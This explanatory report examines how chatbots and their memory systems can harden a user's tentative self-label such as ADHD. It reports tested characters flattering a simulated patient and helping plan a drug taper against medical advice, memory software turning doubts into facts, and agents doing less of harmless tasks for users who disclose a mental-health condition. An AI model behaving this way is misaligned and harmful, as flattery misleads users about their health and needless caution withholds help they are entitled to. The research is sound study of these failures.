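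One researcher had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of the five characters. The researcher played an adult with diagnosed anxiety and depression who disliked taking Prozac and distrusted the psychiatrist who prescribed it. All five flattered this invented patient and took their side to some degree. Two then supported coming off the drug and offered plans for reducing the dose, and one of those two said, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

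Both characters were more careful at first. When the patient first suggested stopping, one therapist character asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. About 15 messages later, it praised the patient's bravery. The psychiatrist character warned about withdrawal and kept steering the patient back to their doctor, but more than 90 messages after the first suggestion, it too offered to help with a plan. The patient had given neither character a new medical reason and had mostly repeated how they felt, much like the scripted user in Fong's experiment.

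The test used one tester and a script designed to see how the characters would respond to a dissatisfied patient, so another conversation might have gone differently. The patient already had a diagnosis and the test concerned medication, so it doesn't show that these characters would confirm a guess about ADHD. But if a character will eventually agree to something as risky as stopping an antidepressant without a doctor, there is little reason to expect it to challenge a self-label, which sounds harmless.

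The platform warns users to treat everything a character says as fiction, which gives those who read the warning less reason to believe a diagnosis. But the profile and the character's replies contradict the warning, and Hengesbach and Winters doubt that it is enough.

### Whether a chatbot can also loosen a belief

Chatbots can talk people out of beliefs too. In a 2024 experiment in Science, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories are hard to dislodge, so a tentative self-label might well be easier to change.

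GPT-4 Turbo could answer claims about the moon landing with public facts, but it would know only what the invented user told it about her childhood, so it could rarely show that she was wrong. It could still explain that many people without ADHD lose things, ask when the trouble started and suggest that she consider her sleep and her new job. The nocebo education in the Toronto trial suggests that this kind of explanation can help.

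The studies of sycophancy also contain evidence for the hopeful view. Cheng's team built a chatbot that didn't automatically side with users, and people who talked to it judged themselves less favorably and were more willing to make amends than those who talked to the agreeable version. GPT-4o suggested far fewer wrong diagnoses when researchers made it follow a decision tree. Noshin and Sultana cite research suggesting that sycophancy has less effect when the user and the model both express uncertainty. The invented user might therefore do better to ask "What could explain this?" than "Is this ADHD?"

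Resisting the user's framing also has drawbacks, because users are often right, and GPT-4o's tendency to call patients healthy shows that models can also underdiagnose. The invented user needs a reply that would change if her story changed. Developers can test for this by giving a chatbot two versions of the same account, one with trouble since childhood and one where it began with a new job, and checking whether the answer changes.

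The larger obstacle may be commercial. Participants in Cheng's live chats trusted the more agreeable chatbot more and were more inclined to return to it, so a company that made its chatbot better at questioning self-labels could lose users to a competitor that didn't.

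## How a tentative label enters a chatbot's memory

After the invented user closes the chat in which she asked about ADHD, the language model keeps nothing from it. Separate software selects what to save, so her guess may reappear weeks later in that software's wording instead of her own.

### From the conversation to the next prompt

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) describes the three parts of a typical memory system. One extracts short notes from a conversation, another retrieves the relevant notes later, and the third inserts them into the new conversation.

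Suppose a user writes, "I wonder if this could be ADHD. I've been so distracted since I changed jobs." In the extraction step, a language model reads the conversation with instructions to pick out facts worth keeping. It might write, "In March, user wondered whether her distraction since changing jobs could be ADHD," or it might write, "User has ADHD."

A month later, she asks for help planning her week. The software searches its notes for ones close in meaning to her request, finds this one, and inserts it into the prompt, which is the text the model uses to generate its reply. If the prompt contains only the shorter note, the model has no information showing that she was guessing.

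A note may also go through several rewrites. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a design that keeps full conversation logs but searches only the extracted facts when answering. A model updates those facts every few sessions and merges similar ones once 50 new facts have built up. Each rewrite could drop a "maybe", and *HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory systems, found that errors from extraction and updating accumulate in the final answers.

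Stored details do reach the user. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a stress-management chatbot with two groups of 30 people. One version remembered data from a wearable device and brought them up with everyone who used it, partly because the researchers had told it to open with a summary of them. The other version had only the user's written reflection and a short summary of earlier chats, and it recalled past sessions vaguely. A short, definite note is probably easier for a chatbot to bring up again than a vague summary.

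Products store this information in different forms. Saved memories are a list of separate items, such as "User is vegetarian". A chat-history summary is a longer description that software compiles from many conversations and keeps rewriting. A companion app may also keep a persona memory, which describes the character, the user and their relationship, so that the character seems consistent from one conversation to the next. If this memory describes the user as having ADHD, the app may supply that description with every message, even when the user only wants to talk about a film.

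ChatGPT's memory has moved from a list of saved memories toward a summary. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), saved memories arrived in April 2024. A year later the company added "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. In June 2026 it began rolling out a new version of dreaming, along with a summary page that users can read and correct. According to Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), the summary had replaced the list as the default by September, though users could switch back.

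OpenAI designed the new system partly to deal with outdated memories. After a trip, for example, it should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, accuracy over time in OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026. That is a big improvement, but trips have end dates, which makes them easier to update than a guess about ADHD. The guess goes out of date when the invented user gets assessed or changes her mind, and she may never tell the chatbot about either.

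### How a note can lose the doubt, the timing and the source

Researchers have tested separately whether memory software drops a speaker's doubt, signs that something is temporary, and the source of a claim.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, handled uncertain remarks in made-up workplace conversations. In ten trials, someone mentioned in passing that a colleague had been promoted. Both products recorded the remark as fact every time, while a control system that stored each message word for word never did. Mem0, for example, turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into a record that Alice had administrator clearance. The test was small, with ten trials run by one independent researcher, and the remarks were hearsay, whereas the invented user is unsure about herself.

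Both products updated the record when someone said later in the same session that Alice had lost her new role, but when the change happened outside the session, both kept the old fact in all four trials.

Expressions of doubt seem to disappear because summarizing software cuts them as padding. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites an earlier test, *FACTWASH* (2026), in which 55 percent of notes based on conversational hearsay lost the signs that the claim was uncertain or secondhand, compared with 7 percent of notes based on business email. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in parentheses after the claim or in a labeled field, such as "certainty: rumor". A model had to compress each claim, along with seven other notes, into 25 or 12 words.

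Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt 30 percent of the time when it was in the labeled field and 14 percent when it was in parentheses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56 and 41 percent. Making the parentheses longer didn't help. Ordinary phrases like "I wonder if" are the kind that get lost, but the length limits here were extremely tight. In an earlier round with more room, the strongest model kept the doubt every time, so a product that writes longer notes might lose much less of it.

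Software also drops signs that a situation may be temporary. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model rewrote the first as "works at Corvida" and left the second alone. It never made only the opposite change, from "work" to "is working". Mem0 also deleted "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104, though it usually kept a date. Models changed the verb less often in statements from existing conversation collections, where the three main models rewrote between about a sixth and a third of the plain "I am doing" statements this way.

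A similar change would turn the invented user's "I'm having trouble concentrating" into "User has trouble concentrating". The second version sounds like a lasting trait, which an ADHD diagnosis requires. A date on the note would show when she said it, but not that the trouble had only just begun.

The source can matter even more, because the confident claim may have come from the chatbot. If it answers her question with "That does sound like ADHD", the software could store the chatbot's opinion as a fact about her. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for mistakes like this in 50 customer-service conversations. In some versions the user stated a fact or decision, and in others it came only from the assistant, another person or an outside tool. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations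 at least sometimes stored a claim from another source as if the user had made or approved it. The remaining combination avoided the mistake only because it stored none of these claims.

When a claim wasn't the user's, the software kept it without its source in an average of 17.8 percent of cases. It kept only 26 percent of such claims in any form, so about two thirds of those it kept had lost their source. The average varied by model, from 5 percent of cases for GPT-5.5 to 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

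"User has ADHD" is still a hypothetical example, because none of these experiments used a self-label. The experiments make it plausible, since each part of the change has happened to other kinds of statements. They also suggest that the result would depend heavily on which model writes the note.

### What ChatGPT has stored about real users

Two studies examined memories that ChatGPT saved for real users. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Sixty-five of them had stored memories. Zaman and Hoque used data donated in February 2026 by people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

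| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entries | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Users with entries | 65 | 766 |
| Entries saved without an explicit request | 96% | 95.36% |
| Entries containing health information | about 4% | 18% or 41%, depending on the measure |

In both studies, the chatbot usually saved memories without an explicit request. Only about one in twenty saves followed a user message containing words such as "remember" or "save". OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but such requests were evidently the exception. The searches for these words would have missed requests in unusual wording, but probably not enough to change the result. Some people want automatic saving, and leave memory on so that they don't have to repeat themselves.

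The two studies differ much more on health. Dash and colleagues found that 7 percent of all entries contained specially protected personal data, and that 61 percent of those included health information. Even so, 35 percent of participants had some health information stored. OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, including health information, unless the user asked.

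Zaman and Hoque's higher figure of 41 percent is misleading on its own. Most of those entries recorded someone's age, gender or occupation, which the researchers counted because such details can give context to a medical question. The software that sorted the entries also assessed their privacy risk, and it rated 82 percent as containing no personal health data or only general questions. Many of the other 18 percent concerned diet or exercise. Only 135 entries, about 2 percent of the total, fell under stigmatized conditions, a category that combines mental health with reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and drug use.

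Dash and colleagues also classified 52 percent of entries as psychological, but few of these were clinical. The category covered any record of a mental state, and 73 percent of its entries included a wish, preference or goal. Some entries were more personal, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Emotions appeared in 14 percent of the psychological entries, or about 7 percent of all entries.

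Most entries matched what users had written, and 84 percent of the wording overlapped with each person's full history. But this measure can't show whether an entry dropped the user's doubt, because nearly every word of "User has ADHD" could come from the question "Do you think I have ADHD?" The full history also included earlier memory entries. When new entries were compared with only the current conversation, the overlap was 63 percent. Dash and colleagues suspect that old entries influence new ones. If so, one mistaken entry could later seem to support another.

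The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory entry followed from the conversation history. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The guess is harmless, but it turns a request into a fact about the person. ChatGPT can also keep a question tentative. When someone asked what a line by Schopenhauer meant, it recorded that the user was "exploring" the idea. It could likewise record a question about ADHD as a fact about the user or as something the user is exploring.

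Zaman and Hoque claim that ChatGPT condenses temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. That would be close to hardening a tentative self-label, but they support the claim with examples and don't report how often it happened. In one example, the stored entry still described symptoms, a persistent cough and an evening fever. Readers can't check what users originally said, because the paper doesn't print each entry beside the message it came from and Zaman and Hoque had a model replace identifying details in the examples to protect users' privacy.

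Donated data have other limits. The participants were paid volunteers who knew how to export their histories, and people with the most private conversations may have been the least willing to share them. Both studies also cover the older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque couldn't find memory entries in ChatGPT's current data export, or a comparable field in exports from Claude or Gemini. Outside researchers will therefore find it harder to repeat this work on the newer systems.

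### Why memory can make a model more agreeable

What the software keeps also affects how readily a model agrees with a user's mistakes. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer built a test of this called MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests). They started with 598 multiple-choice questions, 398 about science or medicine and 200 about moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer. For each question, a model invented a misconception or a moral view that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which a user expressed that belief to an assistant.

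The researchers then asked a model the original question with no earlier conversation, with the whole conversation, and with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the model had answered correctly without context but now gave the wrong answer that the user's belief suggested. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
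|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory. On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate was 1.6 percent when it had the whole conversation and 40.2 percent when it had Mem0's notes.

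The kind of information Mem0 left out of its notes seems to matter more than the amount. For the moral dilemmas, the software replaced a whole conversation with an average of 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens (words or parts of words). But when the researchers used ordinary summaries of various lengths instead of the notes, sycophancy fell by about half, and shorter summaries weren't consistently worse than longer ones.

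Mem0 mostly recorded what the user said and dropped the assistant's objections. Its sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas was therefore about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). Zep kept more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent when the assistant had objected. When the researchers made Mem0 process the assistant's messages too, its rate dropped from 41.0 to 20.3 percent. This is good evidence that the missing objections caused much of the effect.

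The way the researchers presented the text to the model also contributed to sycophancy. With the same minimal instructions, the sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas was 27.7 percent when the model received notes and 12.6 percent when it received the full conversation. When the researchers presented the full conversation as a set of memories, the rate rose to 21.4 percent. A model may give a statement extra weight simply because it is presented as something to remember about the user.

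The chatbot could reply carefully to the invented user, pointing out that her trouble began with a new job and that ADHD starts in childhood, but the software might then save only her suspicion that she has ADHD. The next conversation would start with the label but not the reasons to doubt it.

MIST doesn't show how large this effect would be for a self-label. On the medical questions, which are the closest in subject, the increase was only two or three percentage points. The moral dilemmas may have produced more sycophancy because a note about someone's values looks like a preference to respect, while a note about a mistaken fact looks like an error. A self-label resembles both kinds of note. MIST also used simulated conversations, with at most four messages from each side, and tested memory systems that developers add to their own products, not ChatGPT's.

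Memory also helped when the user was right. Given Mem0's notes from a user who held the correct view, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer on 87 percent of the moral dilemmas and 38 percent of the science questions. When a mistaken user accepted the assistant's correction during the conversation, Mem0's rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. If the invented user ends her chat with "You're right, it's probably the new job", the software will probably take that into account, but if she reaches that conclusion only after the chat, her old guess stays in its notes.

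### What users can see, correct and delete

ChatGPT users can check some of what the chatbot has stored. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can open the memory summary, type a correction, or ask the chatbot what it remembers. A list of sources may also appear under a reply, showing a past chat or saved memory that contributed to it. The available controls vary by plan and region.

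The summary can leave out details that ChatGPT still uses, and the sources may not include everything that shaped a reply. The invented user might find no mention of ADHD in her summary and still get advice influenced by an old chat about it. She might also not know that ChatGPT had saved anything. When Zaman and Hoque tried the older system themselves, the notice that it had updated its memory didn't always appear.

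Removing a label takes more work than correcting it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from. Deleting a chat may not delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. The invented user would have to delete her guess from the summary and the saved memories, then delete every chat, file or connected email that mentions it, to remove it completely. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

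She could also turn memory off, but her past chats would remain, and ChatGPT could draw on them again if she turned it back on. The simplest way to keep a guess out of memory is to ask in a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories unless the user later saves it. Such a chat may still use what ChatGPT already remembers unless she chooses the "Unpersonalized" option before starting. She would also have to think of using a temporary chat before typing her question.

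If the chatbot's summary already says that a user has ADHD, she could replace that with "I wondered about ADHD in March, after a job change, and nobody has assessed me." That would restore the doubt, the timing and the source. But she would have to notice the mistake first, and if the chatbot has made her more certain, "User has ADHD" may look correct.

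## What a remembered label does to later answers

Suppose a chatbot's memory contains the note "User has ADHD". A month later, the user asks whether it is normal to lose track of what people are saying in a two-hour meeting. It is, with or without ADHD, because most people's attention drifts in a meeting that long. But the software has put the note into the prompt, so the model may reply that losing track is typical of ADHD.

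Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, call this kind of mistake memory-induced sycophancy. It occurs when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer whatever the user believes, but a stored belief or personal attribute inappropriately leads the model to defer to the user's view or reinforce it. The user needn't mention the belief in the question, and may have forgotten telling the chatbot about it. Using a relevant memory is not a failure. For example, a chatbot may leave meat out of a recipe because it remembers that the user is vegetarian.

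### Tests with invented users

Pulipaka and colleagues built 200 tests of memory-induced sycophancy, each pairing a question with a short list of memories about an invented user. A model wrote the pairs, and a search procedure repeatedly varied them, favoring the versions that most reliably made other models fail. People then discarded any that seemed unnatural. The researchers ran each test three times on each of 18 models, and another model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence from the memories. A model failed a test if any of its three answers scored 3 or more.

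By this standard, the median model failed 97.8 percent of the tests. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59 percent, and three models failed every test. On average, models failed 88.9 percent of the tests about health and 96.1 percent of those about the user's identity. A self-label is both a health belief and, for many people, part of their identity.

These failure rates are high partly because the search selected questions that models get wrong, and one bad answer in three was enough to fail. If only the first answer counts, the median falls to about 87 percent and GPT-5.2's rate to 36 percent. The scoring model's judgments of what counted as a failure also differed from a human's in 22 percent of a small sample. Pulipaka and colleagues think these tests come close to the risk in real products, but questions chosen for their difficulty can't show how often ordinary users get such answers.

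In a more informative comparison, the researchers gave five of the models the same questions without any memories, and the average failure rate dropped to about 30 percent. This figure may still be too high, because the scoring model still had access to the memories and may have counted coincidental matches as agreement. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced each user's memories with those of another invented user, and the failure rates fell to between 6 and 42 percent. So most of the failures depended on what the memories contained.

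Another 200 tests covered cross-domain leakage, the researchers' term for a memory from one part of someone's life inappropriately affecting an answer about another. The median model failed 53 percent of these, though GPT-5.2 failed only 4 percent. Leakage would matter to the invented user because most of her questions aren't about her health. If she asks how to settle a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot may give her an answer about ADHD.

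*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used longer simulated conversations and actual memory software. Its 1,550 questions cover five tasks. In three of them, the model should not let a memory decide the answer, because the question is about a fact, the preference doesn't apply to the situation, or the memory conflicts with evidence. In the other two, the model should use a valid preference to personalize its answer, or follow the current preference after the user has changed their mind.

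The researchers tested two models with seven memory systems. The table shows how often the models followed a misleading memory on factual questions. The models sometimes gave the same wrong answer without memory.

| What the model had | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27% | 19% |
| The full earlier conversation | 45% | 33% |
| Notes from a memory system | 44–65% | 32–43% |

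The stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was misled less often, but every memory system lowered its accuracy on these questions, from 74 percent without memory to between 56 and 63 percent.

The task in which users change their minds is the most relevant to a tentative self-label. When given the full conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed an outdated preference 16 percent of the time. The rate was between 22 and 25 percent with most memory systems, 41 percent with Mem0, and 49 percent with LightMem. If the invented user says in May that the new job was causing her trouble after all, a chatbot with a memory system like these might still give her advice for ADHD in June.

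She might check a doubtful answer by asking "Are you sure?" When Xiang and colleagues added this question, average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on how the model received its memories. They conclude that the question makes the model rely even more on misleading memories. But accuracy also fell sharply on personalization, where relying on the memory was correct, so the model may have abandoned good answers when challenged. Either way, she would do better to ask what evidence supports the answer.

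### Profiles of real users

Those users were all invented, but for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 American college students. The students spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had five models respond to ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

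Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's actual conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies with no context and the change from that rate, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
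| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a summary of the conversations increased agreement much more than the conversations themselves did. Bensal and colleagues found the same pattern with commercial memory software. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, though, the summary came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and they suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information about the student.

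When the researchers filled the prompt with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the increase did not depend on information about the students. Adding a profile did not make GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, more agreeable, which suggests that developers can prevent the problem, at least for this kind of question.

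In a separate test, the students rated how closely explanations of political topics from two of the models matched their own views. Access to a student's conversations brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views correctly. A chatbot with "User has ADHD" in its memory wouldn't have to infer the user's self-label.

### Advice for people who say they are autistic

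The dilemmas in that study had little to do with what the models knew about the students, but a diagnosis may be a good reason to change the advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), Wohn, Çarık and colleagues measured how much six models changed their advice when a user mentioned being autistic.

The researchers started from 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, for example that they are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they had the models write 120 everyday dilemmas with two options. In one dilemma, coworkers invite the user for drinks after a draining day, and the user asks whether to join them or decline. Each model answered every dilemma ten times with a statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times without it. The researchers collected 345,000 responses, including those from further tests in which users described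 their traits directly.

On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation when the user mentioned autism. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the most, advising users to decline 15.5 percent of the time when they didn't mention autism and 74.4 percent when they did. Most of the models also became more likely to recommend familiar choices over new ones, avoiding a confrontation, and staying home over going on a date. The advice changed significantly in half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The models mainly became more cautious, and their advice barely changed in dilemmas involving other stereotypes about autism, such as those about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

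To see whether stereotypes explained this caution, the researchers also told the models directly that the user had the stereotypical trait, such as being introverted. If the models simply treated "autistic" as "introverted", answers to the same dilemmas should have shifted most in both tests. This was partly true of some models for invitations. Across all the stereotypes, the average correlation between the shifts in the two tests was only between 0.01 and 0.33, so something else must account for much of the caution.

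The researchers then showed examples to 11 formally diagnosed autistic adults, who disagreed about whether the changes were helpful. One appreciated the cautious advice because she didn't want a chatbot to push her into something that would lead to burnout. Another objected, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Advice against asking someone out made one participant furious, while another thought it made some sense.

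Wohn and colleagues call this the safety-opportunity paradox, meaning that the same cautious advice can spare someone a bad evening or make them miss one they would have enjoyed. Some participants found it helpful in one situation and patronizing in another. The changes are also hard to call simply bias, because people who mention that they are autistic usually want the advice to take it into account. Declining may be right for someone who finds bars painfully loud, but wrong for someone who is lonely and would enjoy the company. The word "autistic" alone doesn't distinguish these two users, but a question about what the user finds hard about such evenings could.

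Explanations also affected how participants judged the advice. One participant saw a chart of the changes and assumed the model was being condescending, but viewed the advice more favorably after reading that it was meant to keep the user comfortable. That revised judgment may have been fair, but an ordinary user sees only the friendly explanation, not the chart showing that the model would have told someone else to go.

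Most participants said they would still mention their autism, and one planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended. Another recommended asking the same question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the answers. Memory makes this comparison harder, because the chatbot may already have the label stored when the user leaves it out.

The study has limits as evidence about stored self-labels. The models are old, they had to choose between two options, and the users stated their autism in the question. Nobody wrote "I wonder if I'm autistic", and a model might respond more carefully to that. But if memory software has already turned a guess into "User is autistic", the model gets much the same information as it would for someone with a diagnosis. The results also don't show what the advice would be for ADHD, which has different stereotypes. A chatbot might steer the invented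 user away from a job with a lot of paperwork rather than parties.

A label might also reduce how much help someone gets. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents harmless multi-step tasks and scored how fully they completed them. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 59.5 percent with no information about the user, 50.7 percent when the request began with a short bio about work and hobbies, and 44.6 percent when the bio also included "I have a mental health condition." GPT-5.2's scores fell from 62.3 to 55.7 to 51.9 percent, while GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. The bio accounted for more of the drop than the disclosure did, and the disclosure's effect was modest and not always statistically reliable.

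### How advice could seem to confirm the label

Suppose a colleague invites the user to a birthday party on Friday. She is tired and asks the chatbot whether to go. The chatbot, which has the note about ADHD, replies that noisy gatherings can be especially draining for people with ADHD and that there is nothing wrong with staying in. She stays home and feels relieved.

After a few such evenings, she notices that she has been avoiding parties and asks whether this could be part of her ADHD. The chatbot says it fits. By now it may also have a note that she finds parties overwhelming. The label helped cause her avoidance, which now looks like new evidence for the label.

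Someone who has just been told that she should stay home will probably do so whether or not she has ADHD, so her staying home is very weak evidence either way. If she had gone and happily followed three conversations in a crowded kitchen, she might have begun to doubt that ADHD was the explanation.

The change could be too gradual to notice. Suppose the chatbot would normally advise her to decline 30 percent of invitations, and that the label multiplies this rate by 2.4, the factor Wohn and colleagues found for autism, bringing it to 72 percent. Suppose also that she follows its advice half the time and otherwise accepts 60 percent of invitations. Out of 20 invitations, she would accept 13 without the label and about 9 with it. Missing four more parties over a year or two wouldn't alarm anyone, but it might be enough for her to start thinking of herself as someone who can't cope with parties.

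Something similar may have happened to Veldmeijer, without a chatbot, when he began to withdraw from company after a clinician suggested autism.

The evidence for this loop is uneven. Researchers have measured how a label affects a chatbot's advice, though the label was autism and the models were older. Cheng's experiments on personal conflicts showed that a chatbot's replies can change what people say they intend to do, but did not show whether people did it. The Toronto workshop made people more likely to believe they had ADHD without any change in their symptoms, so someone could plausibly also reinterpret a few quiet Fridays. Nobody has followed the same users from the stored label to the advice, the behavior and the stronger belief.

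The loop is also easy to interrupt. The invented user might never ask a chatbot about parties, or a friend might drag her along and she might have a good time. The chatbot could also suggest that she go for an hour and leave if she gets tired. That advice would suit her whether or not she has ADHD, and by going she would find out how she copes.

### A simulation of mutual reinforcement

In *Technological folie à deux* (2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed a more general theory of such loops. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. According to the theory, people favor information that fits what they already believe, and chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to what they write. The user's belief therefore shapes the reply, which strengthens the belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next reply. The paper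 calls this bidirectional belief amplification. Reports of delusional users prompted the researchers' concern, but they expect milder forms of this amplification in the wider population.

Researchers tested the idea with simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia. The researchers instructed the chatbot to take one of six roles, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

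The simulation has no formula for updating a belief. Each model simply reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. The researchers then used regression to estimate how strongly each side's paranoia predicted the other's next message, after accounting for the side's own earlier paranoia, the pairing of roles and the stage of the conversation. If *U* is the user's paranoia rating, *C* the chatbot's and *t* the point in the conversation, their results have roughly this form:

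- *U*(*t*) = *a* × *U*(*t* − 1) + 0.374 × *C*(*t* − 1) + other terms
- *C*(*t*) = *b* × *C*(*t* − 1) + 0.450 × *U*(*t* − 1) + other terms

Here *a* and *b* stand for how much of its own earlier paranoia each side carries over. Each side also had a statistically significant influence on the other, so a more paranoid message from either one tended to make the other's next message more paranoid.

A runaway loop of rising paranoia requires mutual influence, but mutual influence doesn't guarantee one. Multiplying the two coefficients gives about 0.17, so only about a sixth of an increase in the user's paranoia returns to the user through the chatbot. Whether the increase grows or fades depends on *a* and *b*, the shares of earlier paranoia that each side carries over. If the two were equal, the increase would keep growing only if each were above about 59 percent.

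The main limitation is that the simulation had no human participants. A language model playing a worried employee may be much easier to influence than a real employee, who can ask a colleague about lunch. The researchers also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so those instructions produced part of the result. Dohnány and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it provides little evidence about human thinking and that much of their theory is speculative.

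The invented user's loop could be weaker than the simulated one because a question about ADHD has a more factual answer, whereas paranoia spreads easily in a conversation about being left out. Her loop could also be stronger if the chatbot has memory. Each simulated conversation started from nothing and ended after ten turns, but a chatbot with memory could carry a belief from the end of one conversation into the next. Dohnány and colleagues include stored memories in their diagram of how a personalized chatbot works, but they didn't simulate them.

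They also observe that chatbots, compared with people, tend to change their position too readily when challenged. This suggests a way out of the loop, because a user who comes back with doubts may find that the chatbot now agrees with those doubts, unless its memory still biases it toward the old belief.

### Counting agreement as evidence

Even without a change in behavior, a person can become too certain by counting the same opinion several times. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she has ADHD, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then fails a test that 75 percent of people with ADHD and 25 percent of people without it would fail. This result is three times as likely if she has ADHD, so her odds should rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

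She tells a chatbot about the result, and over the next few weeks it agrees three times that she probably has ADHD. She assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if she has ADHD as it would be if she didn't, so each agreement doubles the odds she gives to having it. But this chatbot agrees with everyone, so those odds shouldn't change.

| | Her belief if she doubles the odds each time | What the evidence supports |
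|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After the test | 43% | 43% |
| After one agreement | 60% | 43% |
| After two agreements | 75% | 43% |
| After three agreements | 86% | 43% |

Since the test, she has gone from thinking she probably doesn't have ADHD to being fairly sure she does, although the chatbot has given her no new evidence. Each step seems modest because she doubles the odds, as she would after hearing a somewhat reliable second opinion.

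The error also makes later evidence less effective. Suppose her mother now finds school reports praising her concentration, and such reports are four times more likely for someone without ADHD than for someone with it. If she had ignored the agreements, her belief would fall from 43 percent to about 16 percent. Because she counted them, it falls from 86 percent to 60 percent, and she still thinks she probably has ADHD. She has weighed the reports correctly, so she would seem reasonable to an observer.

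Most chatbots don't agree with everyone, so a first agreement may be some evidence. If the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when the person has ADHD, she should raise her estimate to 60 percent. But the next two agreements add almost nothing if the chatbot is responding to the same story. Memory makes the repetition harder to recognize, because the label may come up weeks later in a conversation about something else and look like a new observation, even though it originally came from her.

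### When remembered context helps

People use memory because it can improve the answers. Someone who gets overwhelmed in loud places may need different advice about a party, and shouldn't have to explain this every time. Several of the autistic participants found advice that took account of their autism more specific and easier to act on.

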